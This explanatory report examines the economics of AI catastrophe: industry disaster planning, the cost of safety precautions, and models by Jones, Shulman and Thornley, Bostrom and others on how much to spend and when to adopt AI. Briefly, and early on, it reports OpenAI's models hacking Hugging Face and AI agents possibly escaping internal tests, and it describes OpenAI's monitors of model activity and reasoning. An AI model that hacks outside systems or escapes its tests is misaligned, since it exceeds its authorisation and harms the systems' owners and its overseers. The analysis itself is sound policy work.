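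Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to Curi. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack could come from a criminal who finds a new use for a public model, or from a group of AI agents that escapes during a company's internal tests. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

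That forecast deserves some caution because insiders have often been wrong about dates, and "major event" could mean anything from a day without card payments to thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it holds exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning includes trying to imagine the worst cases, but the executives are mainly hurrying to educate members of Congress. They want to shape the bills that politicians will turn to after a first disaster. This strategy is consistent with Kingdon's theory, and Kefauver's bill shows how much influence a ready draft can have. But the companies under investigation after a disaster may then have helped to write the law passed in response. They know more about the technology than almost anyone in Congress, so their advice could improve a hurried law, but they also have an obvious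 reason to prefer rules that they can easily meet.

Some Democrats have already proposed banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pausing advanced development. A bill requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI has support from both parties and from some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could switch off every system. The companies' planners expect Democrats to move quickly to restrict AI after a disaster, but they also expect obstacles. Many members of Congress know little about AI, and the economy now depends so heavily on building data centres that a sudden stop could cause a recession. A new law would also do little about the capable open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

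## What precaution costs and how much is worth spending

A law that abruptly stopped data-centre construction would be among the most expensive precautions against an AI catastrophe, while requiring companies to publish their safety policies would be among the cheapest. To compare them, a government has to count the money people spend on precautions, including staff, computing and paperwork. It also has to count the benefits they forgo, including useful products that arrive late or never and perhaps the lives that AI-designed medicines would have saved in the meantime. These benefits are harder to count because nobody can observe a product that a rule prevented.

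### Money spent

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is one of the few AI safeguards with a published estimate of its overhead. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything worrying to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing for the monitored work, but the amount varies widely between tasks.

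The 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, not to its total. The monitoring covers training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, plus all tool use by Astra. A spokesperson said the figure reflected internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored work made up 30% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI also had little reason to make its safety effort look small, because its models had just hacked Hugging Face.

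Accidents cost money too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimated OpenAI had used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the hack. That estimate excludes staff time and the work of rebuilding its research systems, which OpenAI said came at "great cost".

Estimates of what the EU AI Act would cost vary with who made them. In 2021 the European Commission, which proposed the law, estimated that the supplier of a typical "high-risk" AI system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost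 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that only companies that had been doing none of the required work would face the highest costs.

Neither estimate is much use for judging precautions against a catastrophe. The Act's high-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, and the EU added duties for general-purpose models only later.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked several AI models to estimate the work that a draft of New York's RAISE Act would require. Their answers ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or $300,000 to $840,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, and $840,000 is less than 0.2% of that. AI models' guesses about a draft are weak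 evidence, but a company of that size could afford even ten times as much. The estimates cover only the paperwork, however, and the safeguards that a company describes in it could cost far more.

Fixed costs like these favour large firms. A $5 million compliance bill is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Europe's 2018 privacy law seems to have had this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining market share. SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies from most of this, but it also means that a small company training a dangerous model faces fewer requirements. The cost of monitoring, by contrast, rises with the amount of computing, so a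 small developer pays roughly the same percentage as a large one.

### Benefits forgone

OpenAI also gave up time when it paused some training for two weeks and slowed its work on Astra. Axios reported that the Astra slowdown could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

Suppose a new OpenAI model would bring in $10 billion a year. A two-week delay would then postpone about $380 million of sales. The loss to society could be smaller, because customers who switch to a rival's model still get most of the benefit, even though OpenAI loses their money. It could also be larger if, for example, a hospital has to wait for a tool that nobody else sells, because OpenAI's lost sales don't include the harm to patients.

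Legal risk can also discourage inventions before anyone sells them. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied an example in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, after some jaw implants failed, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of material for each one. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants because courts might hold them liable in future cases. Patenting of implants fell by about 35% relative to other medical devices.

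Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it lost little by leaving. An AI company might likewise refuse to serve makers of medical software if they generated little revenue and posed a large legal risk. But patients may have lost less than the fall in patents suggests, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. Liability can also encourage invention. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals reduced patenting of medical devices, perhaps because buyers then had less reason to pay for safer ones.

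The biggest economic worry is that a strict rule could end the investment boom. The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Barack Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. If that investment stopped suddenly, builders and chip suppliers would lose work at once. Furman cautioned that without the boom, the rest of the economy would have grown more and made up some of the difference, because the boom has raised interest rates and electricity prices for everyone else.

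Investment is a cost people bear in the hope of later benefits, so cancelling a $10 billion data centre does not make society $10 billion poorer. Some precautions also increase demand for data centres. For example, if every developer copied OpenAI's monitoring, all of them would need more computing.

Precaution can also raise the benefits people get from AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that companies and countries should compete for the benefits that remain after losses from accidents and misuse. As an invented example, suppose AI brings each of two countries $100 billion a year. The first country starts two years earlier but loses 30% of the benefit to accidents, while the second takes more precautions and loses only 10%. The second country's total net benefit catches up nine years after the first country started, and stays ahead from then on.

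Jackson's argument works best for frequent, moderate accidents, because the company or country that suffers them has a reason to prevent them. Companies seem to have room for improvement. In a Deloitte survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature rules for governing AI agents. Jackson works for RAND, and the RAND centre that published the paper receives gifts from philanthropies that also fund work on AI risk. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

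### Charles Jones's model

Deciding how much to spend on safety requires putting a dollar value on reducing risk. Governments already use one, the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay people receive for dangerous jobs. If workers each want $1,000 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 workers will together receive $10 million for one expected death. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million or slightly more.

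Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this value to human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, describes a typical person who can either consume their income or spend some of it on lowering a one-time risk from AI. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment as it adds in expected future life. At that point,

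s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the risk of extinction. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption.

Jones first does a rough calculation with deliberately low numbers. Dividing the value of a life, $10 million, by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. He sets the risk at 1% over the next two decades and effectiveness at 0.01, which means 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to only 0.9999%. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, or about $550 billion a year for the United States. In January 2025 he wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

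The full model replaces the fixed value of η with a curve on which each extra dollar does less than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀. Spending x can remove only a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. People have ten years to spend before the danger arrives. The table shows results from the March draft, with dollar figures based on a US economy of $31 trillion.

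| Assumptions | Best yearly spending | In dollars a year | Risk before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | $4.9 trillion | 1% falls to 0.67% |
| The initial risk is half as large | 8.3% | $2.6 trillion | 0.5% falls to 0.39% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | $1.8 trillion | 1% falls to 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | $2.2 trillion | 1% falls to 0.93% |
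| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% | $9.1 trillion | 1% falls to 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In the abstracts of both the draft and the published chapter, Jones's main claims are that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases and that 5% could be, depending on how well the spending works.

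In 33.1% of the runs, the best amount was zero. This happens when even the first dollar is worth more than the safety it buys, because the risk is small or spending barely reduces it. With the other inputs at Jones's baseline values, the best amount is zero when the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters described earlier gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is only about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly, so the best amount under their forecast is zero. The AI experts' 3% works out at about 0.4% a decade, for which the model gives nearly 6% of GDP.

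### A problem in the baseline

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, since GDP per person is about $85,000. The spending lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost.

The March draft appears to mix two time periods. It calculates the effect of safety spending over ten years but divides the value of life by one year's consumption. Dividing by ten years' consumption would make v about 18 instead of 180. The rough calculation would then give 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year, and optimal spending in the baseline would be zero.

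This correction removes Jones's most striking result, that even a 1% risk would justify spending more than a seventh of the economy on safety. With the baseline's other assumptions, spending is still worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is again around 8% of GDP a year. Many AI researchers consider a 5% risk plausible, though not necessarily within ten years.

The value of life is also less certain for large risks than for small ones. The usual figure comes from people who face tiny extra risks. Scaling it up implies that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Some people could spread the payment over a decade, but many could not afford it.

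Jones supports his figures with the example of COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 per person, in response to a disease that he says carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding that whole risk would have been worth $30,000 per person. Many people died anyway, so the country got only part of that benefit. The example is better evidence of what a rich country will give up in an emergency than of what it should give up, and Jones doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

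### Working backwards from the cost

RAND researchers have tried to avoid some of these guesses by asking what would have to be true for a precaution to be worth its cost. In October 2025 Brian Jackson and David Frelinger did this for different ways of preventing or responding to AI disasters. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) applies a similar break-even analysis to a large national research programme, under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

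The method rearranges the rule from the first section to find the share of the risk that a measure must remove to break even:

r = C / (p × H)

Suppose a government plans to spend $100 billion on AI safety research over ten years. The table shows how much of the harm from an AI catastrophe the research would have to prevent to justify its cost. The figures are invented and leave out the discount economists apply to future benefits.

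| What the programme might prevent | Expected loss over ten years | Share it must prevent to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $10 trillion disaster with a 2% chance | $200 billion | 50% |
| Frequent accidents that cost $50 billion a year | $500 billion | 20% |
| The death of all 340 million Americans, with a 0.1% chance | $3.4 trillion | 3% |
| The same, with a 1% chance | $34 trillion | 0.3% |

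Break-even analysis shows what people have to believe to support the programme, but not whether the programme would work. Someone who worries mainly about a $10 trillion disaster should demand strong evidence, because few research programmes eliminate half of a danger. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction needs to believe only that the programme would remove 1/340 of that risk. The second row is the easiest to test, because ordinary accidents are frequent enough to count before and after a new safeguard.

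A very small break-even figure can also be misleading. Almost any programme might reduce a risk by 0.3%, but a bad one might increase it by the same amount, for example by producing safety techniques that mainly help companies build more dangerous models faster. Supporters have to show that a programme is more likely to help than to harm, and by enough to matter.

### The argument without future generations

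Some people support much higher spending because extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, gives those lives great weight. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this view to justify spending more. They also think the view goes too far, since it could justify imposing extreme hardship on people today for a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction, and no democratic government could keep voters' support for such a policy.

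Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider catastrophes in which nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least five billion people. They propose measures against all three, budget $400 billion for them over ten years, and assume that the measures would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

If a catastrophe kills five of every nine people, the programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays immediately but the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. People already alive would receive about 80% of that, or $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost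 even for a voter who cares nothing about future generations.

Shulman and Thornley chose a low value of life and a high discount rate, both of which make their case harder to establish. But the 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe is their own judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their best guess is five. This thought experiment makes the assumption clear but provides no evidence for it.

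Most of the $400 billion programme is for pandemic measures, including a network that would look for new pathogens in waste water. Shulman and Thornley calculate that those measures would be worthwhile even if they only reduced the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, or about $1 billion a year. At the same values, this spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Spending on this scale is much easier to defend than spending 16% of GDP.

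International cooperation could justify more spending. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, because it would make people in all of them safer.

### What money can and cannot buy

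All these calculations depend on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In Jones's baseline, even the most effective early spending would have to reach about $9 trillion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion is enough for the same reduction, which makes each dollar more than 20 times as effective. Their risks and measures differ from his, so the comparison is rough. But a gap that large is enough to change the amount worth spending from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

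Asking experts may narrow the range of estimates. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 US experts, conducted in several rounds because the effectiveness of existing legal and policy measures was so uncertain. Such a survey can show which measures experts find most promising, but it can't replace observing what the measures do, especially for disasters that have never happened.

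Some precautions are not yet available at any price. For example, RAND judged that no company could yet keep out the most capable state hackers. More money might speed up the research but wouldn't provide that security next month. A government also can't simply pay a rival country to stop a secret training run, because it would need a way to check that the rival had stopped.

Other measures lose their value over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after one developer demonstrates a dangerous ability. Better hardware and algorithms make the ability cheaper to copy, so more people have a reason to acquire it. If copying it cost $1 billion at first and the price halved every year, it would cost about $1 million after ten years. Officials who began by watching a few large companies would then have to watch thousands of small groups. Spending on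 controls may still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare, but a government should value it as a delay, not permanent protection.

Jones's formula leaves out these limits because it treats safety as something people can buy in any quantity. At $1 million a year for each researcher and their computing, 1% of US GDP would pay for 310,000 researchers, far more than now work on AI safety. A sudden increase on that scale would mostly raise salaries and attract people with little relevant experience. AI systems could ease the shortage of experienced researchers. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. If they do, more of the money could go to computing, though people would still have to check the models' work.

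### What people spend now

No reliable total exists for AI safety spending, partly because companies rarely separate it from other research. The available figures still differ enough to be informative.

| Spending | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| US National Science Foundation grants for AI safety, announced in 2023 | $20 million in total |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 | About £66 million a year |
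| Shulman and Thornley's proposal for AI | Up to $1 billion a year |
| All US federal AI research outside defence, 2025 | About $3.3 billion a year |
| Jones's rough calculation, using ten years' consumption | About $56 billion a year |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | More than $109 billion |
| 1% of US GDP | About $310 billion a year |

The federal and private investment figures come from CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, which also notes that a national commission had called for $16 billion of federal AI research by 2025. The United States therefore spends much less on AI research of any kind than its own advisers wanted, and only part of that goes to safety. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI funding, reports that about 6% went to making AI systems robust and 2% to interpretability, the study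 of how they work inside. If the same shares applied to all $3.3 billion, those two fields would receive about $260 million a year. The federation was arguing for more money, so it had a reason to stress how small the shares were.

Companies probably spend more on safety than governments do. If a company used $5 billion worth of computing a year on work it monitored the way OpenAI does, the monitoring alone would cost $1 billion, or 50 times the National Science Foundation's grants. Outsiders can't easily check such spending, and companies' promises are a poor guide to it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team responsible had never received anything close to that.

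Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is probably right about public spending, even after the correction to his model. An extra billion dollars a year would pay for itself with only a tiny effect, and governments could find enough qualified people to use it. The evidence for spending 1% of GDP is much weaker, because that much is justified only if there is a large risk within about a decade and safety measures keep working as spending rises more than a hundredfold. That sum would also be nearly three times what private investors put into AI in the United States in 2024.

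Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. A 10% tax on all US private AI investment in 2024 would have raised about $11 billion. That is far less than 1% of GDP, but more than three times the federal budget for AI research outside defence. The tax would make AI development slightly more expensive, which would again delay products.

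Some of the new money could go towards measuring how well safeguards work. Companies could replay their past incidents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, and publish how many each safeguard would have caught, how quickly, and how much computing it would have used. Such tests would cover only known kinds of failure, but they would give economists a measured value for at least part of η.

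## Whether to act now or wait to learn more

A break-even calculation can show whether a precaution is worth its cost today, but it leaves out the option of delaying a technology and deciding later. Delay can be better than either releasing the technology immediately or banning it permanently, depending on whether people will learn anything in the meantime. Economists who model AI make very different assumptions about whether they will.

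### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible decision needs a stronger case than a reversible one. A government that is considering flooding a valley to build a dam can wait and still build it next year. But if it floods the valley and then learns that the valley was worth more than the electricity, it can't get the valley back. The benefit of keeping the choice open until the government knows more is called option value.

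The same reasoning applies to a new AI system. Suppose the system yields a benefit B in each of two years, but there is a probability p that using it also causes irreversible damage D. Adopting it now is worth, on average,

2B − pD

If a year's wait reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous, people will adopt it in the second year only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth

(1 − p)B

With p at 10%, adopting now is worth 2B − 0.1D and waiting is worth 0.9B, so waiting wins once D exceeds 11B.

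A government that compared adoption only with a permanent ban would adopt whenever D is below 20B, because adoption then has a positive expected value. If D is 15B, adopting now is worth 0.5B and waiting is worth 0.9B, so the government would give up 0.4B in expected value by adopting immediately.

Waiting looks even better if the technology will be useful for a long time. If the benefits last 20 years, waiting a year is the better choice when the damage exceeds 29B, or about one and a half times the total benefit. In the two-year example, the damage had to exceed five and a half times the total benefit.

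All this assumes that waiting reveals whether the system is dangerous. Suppose instead that a year of research would detect only some dangerous systems, though it would never flag a safe one. If it detects 80% of them, waiting in the two-year example is better than immediate adoption once the damage exceeds 13.5B. If it detects only half, waiting is never the best choice, because immediate adoption is better when the damage is small enough for the system to be worth using, and a ban is better otherwise. For waiting to be worthwhile at any level of damage, the research has to detect at least 53% of dangerous systems.

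If the danger shows only through use, people learn nothing by waiting. A year later the risk is still 10%, and they have lost B. In that case they should either adopt now or never adopt, and the dividing line between those choices goes back to 20B.

The value of keeping options open doesn't always favour holding a technology back. Precautions can also be hard to undo, and lifting them later doesn't help patients who died while a cure was delayed.

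### If time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that the danger becomes clearer over time, no matter how few people use the technology. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. The disaster would damage every sector using the technology, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

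Every quiet year is mildly good news. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is how much more the new technology (N) produces this year than the old one (O). On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket is the lasting loss for a stuck sector, which depends on the damage δ (as a multiple of the new technology's output), the growth rates g and the discount rate ρ.

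The best path is to start with the sectors where the new technology could do the least harm and speed up later. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption on this path takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its power. At the 4% discount rate in the example, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is equivalent to losing $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits of safe use are also enormous, but a short delay barely reduces them. This result applies only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For smaller harms, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

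Companies left to themselves would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology would slow them down, but a single tax rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that damages democracy, and would be among the first to switch. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

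The argument's weak point is its account of how people learn. With the numbers in the example, the formula allows no sector to use the new technology for roughly the first 18 years if the technology grows by 2.6%, or the first nine if it grows by 3.8%. During that time, people would grow more confident about a technology nobody was using. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for hacking, since Britain's AI Security Institute could measure Claude Mythos Preview's skill on simulated networks. It is harder to believe for effects on schools or elections, which depend on how millions of people behave.

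### If only use reveals it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people can learn whether AI is harmful only if it is used. A planner chooses how much of the economy will use AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy using it.

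Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and a harm of 5 in each period if AI turns out to be harmful. Ignore discounting, and put the chance that AI is harmful at 30%. If people can withdraw AI later, using it everywhere in the first period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.5. But this reveals the truth, so in the second period people keep AI only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7. The total is 0.2, so it pays to adopt the technology even though the first period, taken alone, is a bad bet on average. Full adoption is worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches 33%, compared with 20% if nobody could learn. (The formula printed in Gans's draft would give 50%, because of a minus sign that should be a plus.)

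If people can't withdraw AI once they adopt it, the planner has a reason to start with part of the economy. At a 15% chance of harm, a planner who can learn does best by adopting AI in about 71% of the economy, whereas one who can't would adopt it everywhere. At 22%, the planner who can learn does best by trying it in about 44% of the economy instead of rejecting it entirely, as the other would. The table shows how the opportunity to learn changes early adoption in general, according to Gans.

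| How people learn about harm | If they can undo adoption | If they can't undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, faster if it looks somewhat harmful |
| Through research, without use | No change | Slower if AI looks beneficial on balance, otherwise no change |

Gans also finds that preparing to limit harm can replace some of this learning. If people can withdraw AI, a government that has already strengthened its defences against fraud and cyberattacks has less to gain from rushing AI into use to find out how much harm it does.

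Gans had in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation, which start small and leave time to respond. The argument applies poorly to the worst catastrophes, because if an AI system kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. Early use may also give false comfort if the danger arises only in a later, more capable model. For example, millions of harmless conversations with a chatbot provide little evidence that an agent able to rent its own servers would be safe.

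### A trial before release

Sam Altman has said that the only proper way to deal with the risks of AI is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote him in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and model a more controlled version, in which a developer first releases a system to a limited number of users and a regulator then decides whether to allow its release to everyone.

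The chance that a trial reveals anything rises with the number of users, steeply at first and then more slowly. As an invented example, suppose the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of users, and a trial with a million users would certainly be informative. A trial with 10,000 users would then have a 10% chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 would have a 50% chance. Each extra user also adds to the expected harm, so the regulator limits the trial to the size at which adding one more user would increase the expected harm by as much as the extra information is worth. If the risk looks low enough from the start, the regulator skips the trial and allows full release.

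Economists usually prefer to tax a harm, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can fail if developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a system would earn $2 billion, and the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it will do $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the system should not be released. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $0.5 billion in damages and releases it. The regulator could charge a tax in advance that corrects for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it works whatever the developer believes.

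The trial is useful only if the regulator can end it and withdraw the system. If the first release is irreversible, the trial stage disappears from the analysis, and the regulator approves any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Trials are therefore much better suited to AI models that run on a company's own servers, where the company can switch them off, than to models whose weights have been published and can't be withdrawn.

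Guerreiro and colleagues present Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of such a trial, but it fits only partly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely to give defenders a head start, and no regulator decided when the restriction should end. A trial among trusted organisations also reveals little about what criminals would do. Trials are good at exposing common harms but can easily miss the rare ones that would start most catastrophes. If one person in a million would attempt a mass attack, even a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have only a 1% chance of including such a person.

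### Growth against extinction

The harm considered so far has been a loss of output or welfare that people survive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) instead weighs faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone.

In Jones's simplest model, people decide how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep running the AI. As they grow richer, they value life more highly compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% even at today's value of life, so they should never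 start.

How soon people should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption comes to add less to their well-being. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, as economists often assume, they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Another common assumption is that well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. In Jones's main example of this, they should stop the same AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

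Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people accept some risk of extinction once and then keep the AI for good. If well-being has an upper limit, as in the main example, they should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise to 29%, because people who already have plenty gain much more from another century of life than from more consumption.

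Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. With a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk in return for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too.

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include it and adds 2% growth when the AI is off. The extra growth makes AI less necessary, and in one case it shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tests a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if people continue to gain a lot from extra consumption, and even then only if they discount the future lightly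 or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case it raises the value of the future by about 3%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in a related table of the best pause lengths. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases where the original code showed no pause. The exact lengths matter less than how easily a small change in the model can change whether pausing is best at all.

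### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, so many readers were surprised when Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that a large risk of it could be worth taking. The paper considers only people who are alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would make them as healthy as 20-year-olds for good, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

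(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. More generally, with yearly death rates m and quality of life q before (0) and after (1) the launch, x must be below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If people could expect only 60 more years of life with superintelligence, compared with 40 without it, the limit on acceptable risk would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

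A patient may do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is today's risk, and r is the rate at which it falls (if the risk falls by a share g each year, r is −ln(1 − g)). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The table applies the formula to Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

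| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when research reduces the risk at a medium-to-slow pace. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, little risk remains after a short wait. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the safety gained by waiting another year usually doesn't outweigh the deaths caused by the delay. At rates in between, each year reduces the risk enough to justify waiting, but it takes many years to make the risk low.

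If launching an AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and research cuts that risk by a tenth every year, waiting the first year lowers it by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to only a little over 1% of the population. After 9.4 years, the benefit and harm of waiting longer are equal, and people should launch. The risk of killing everyone is still 19% at that point.

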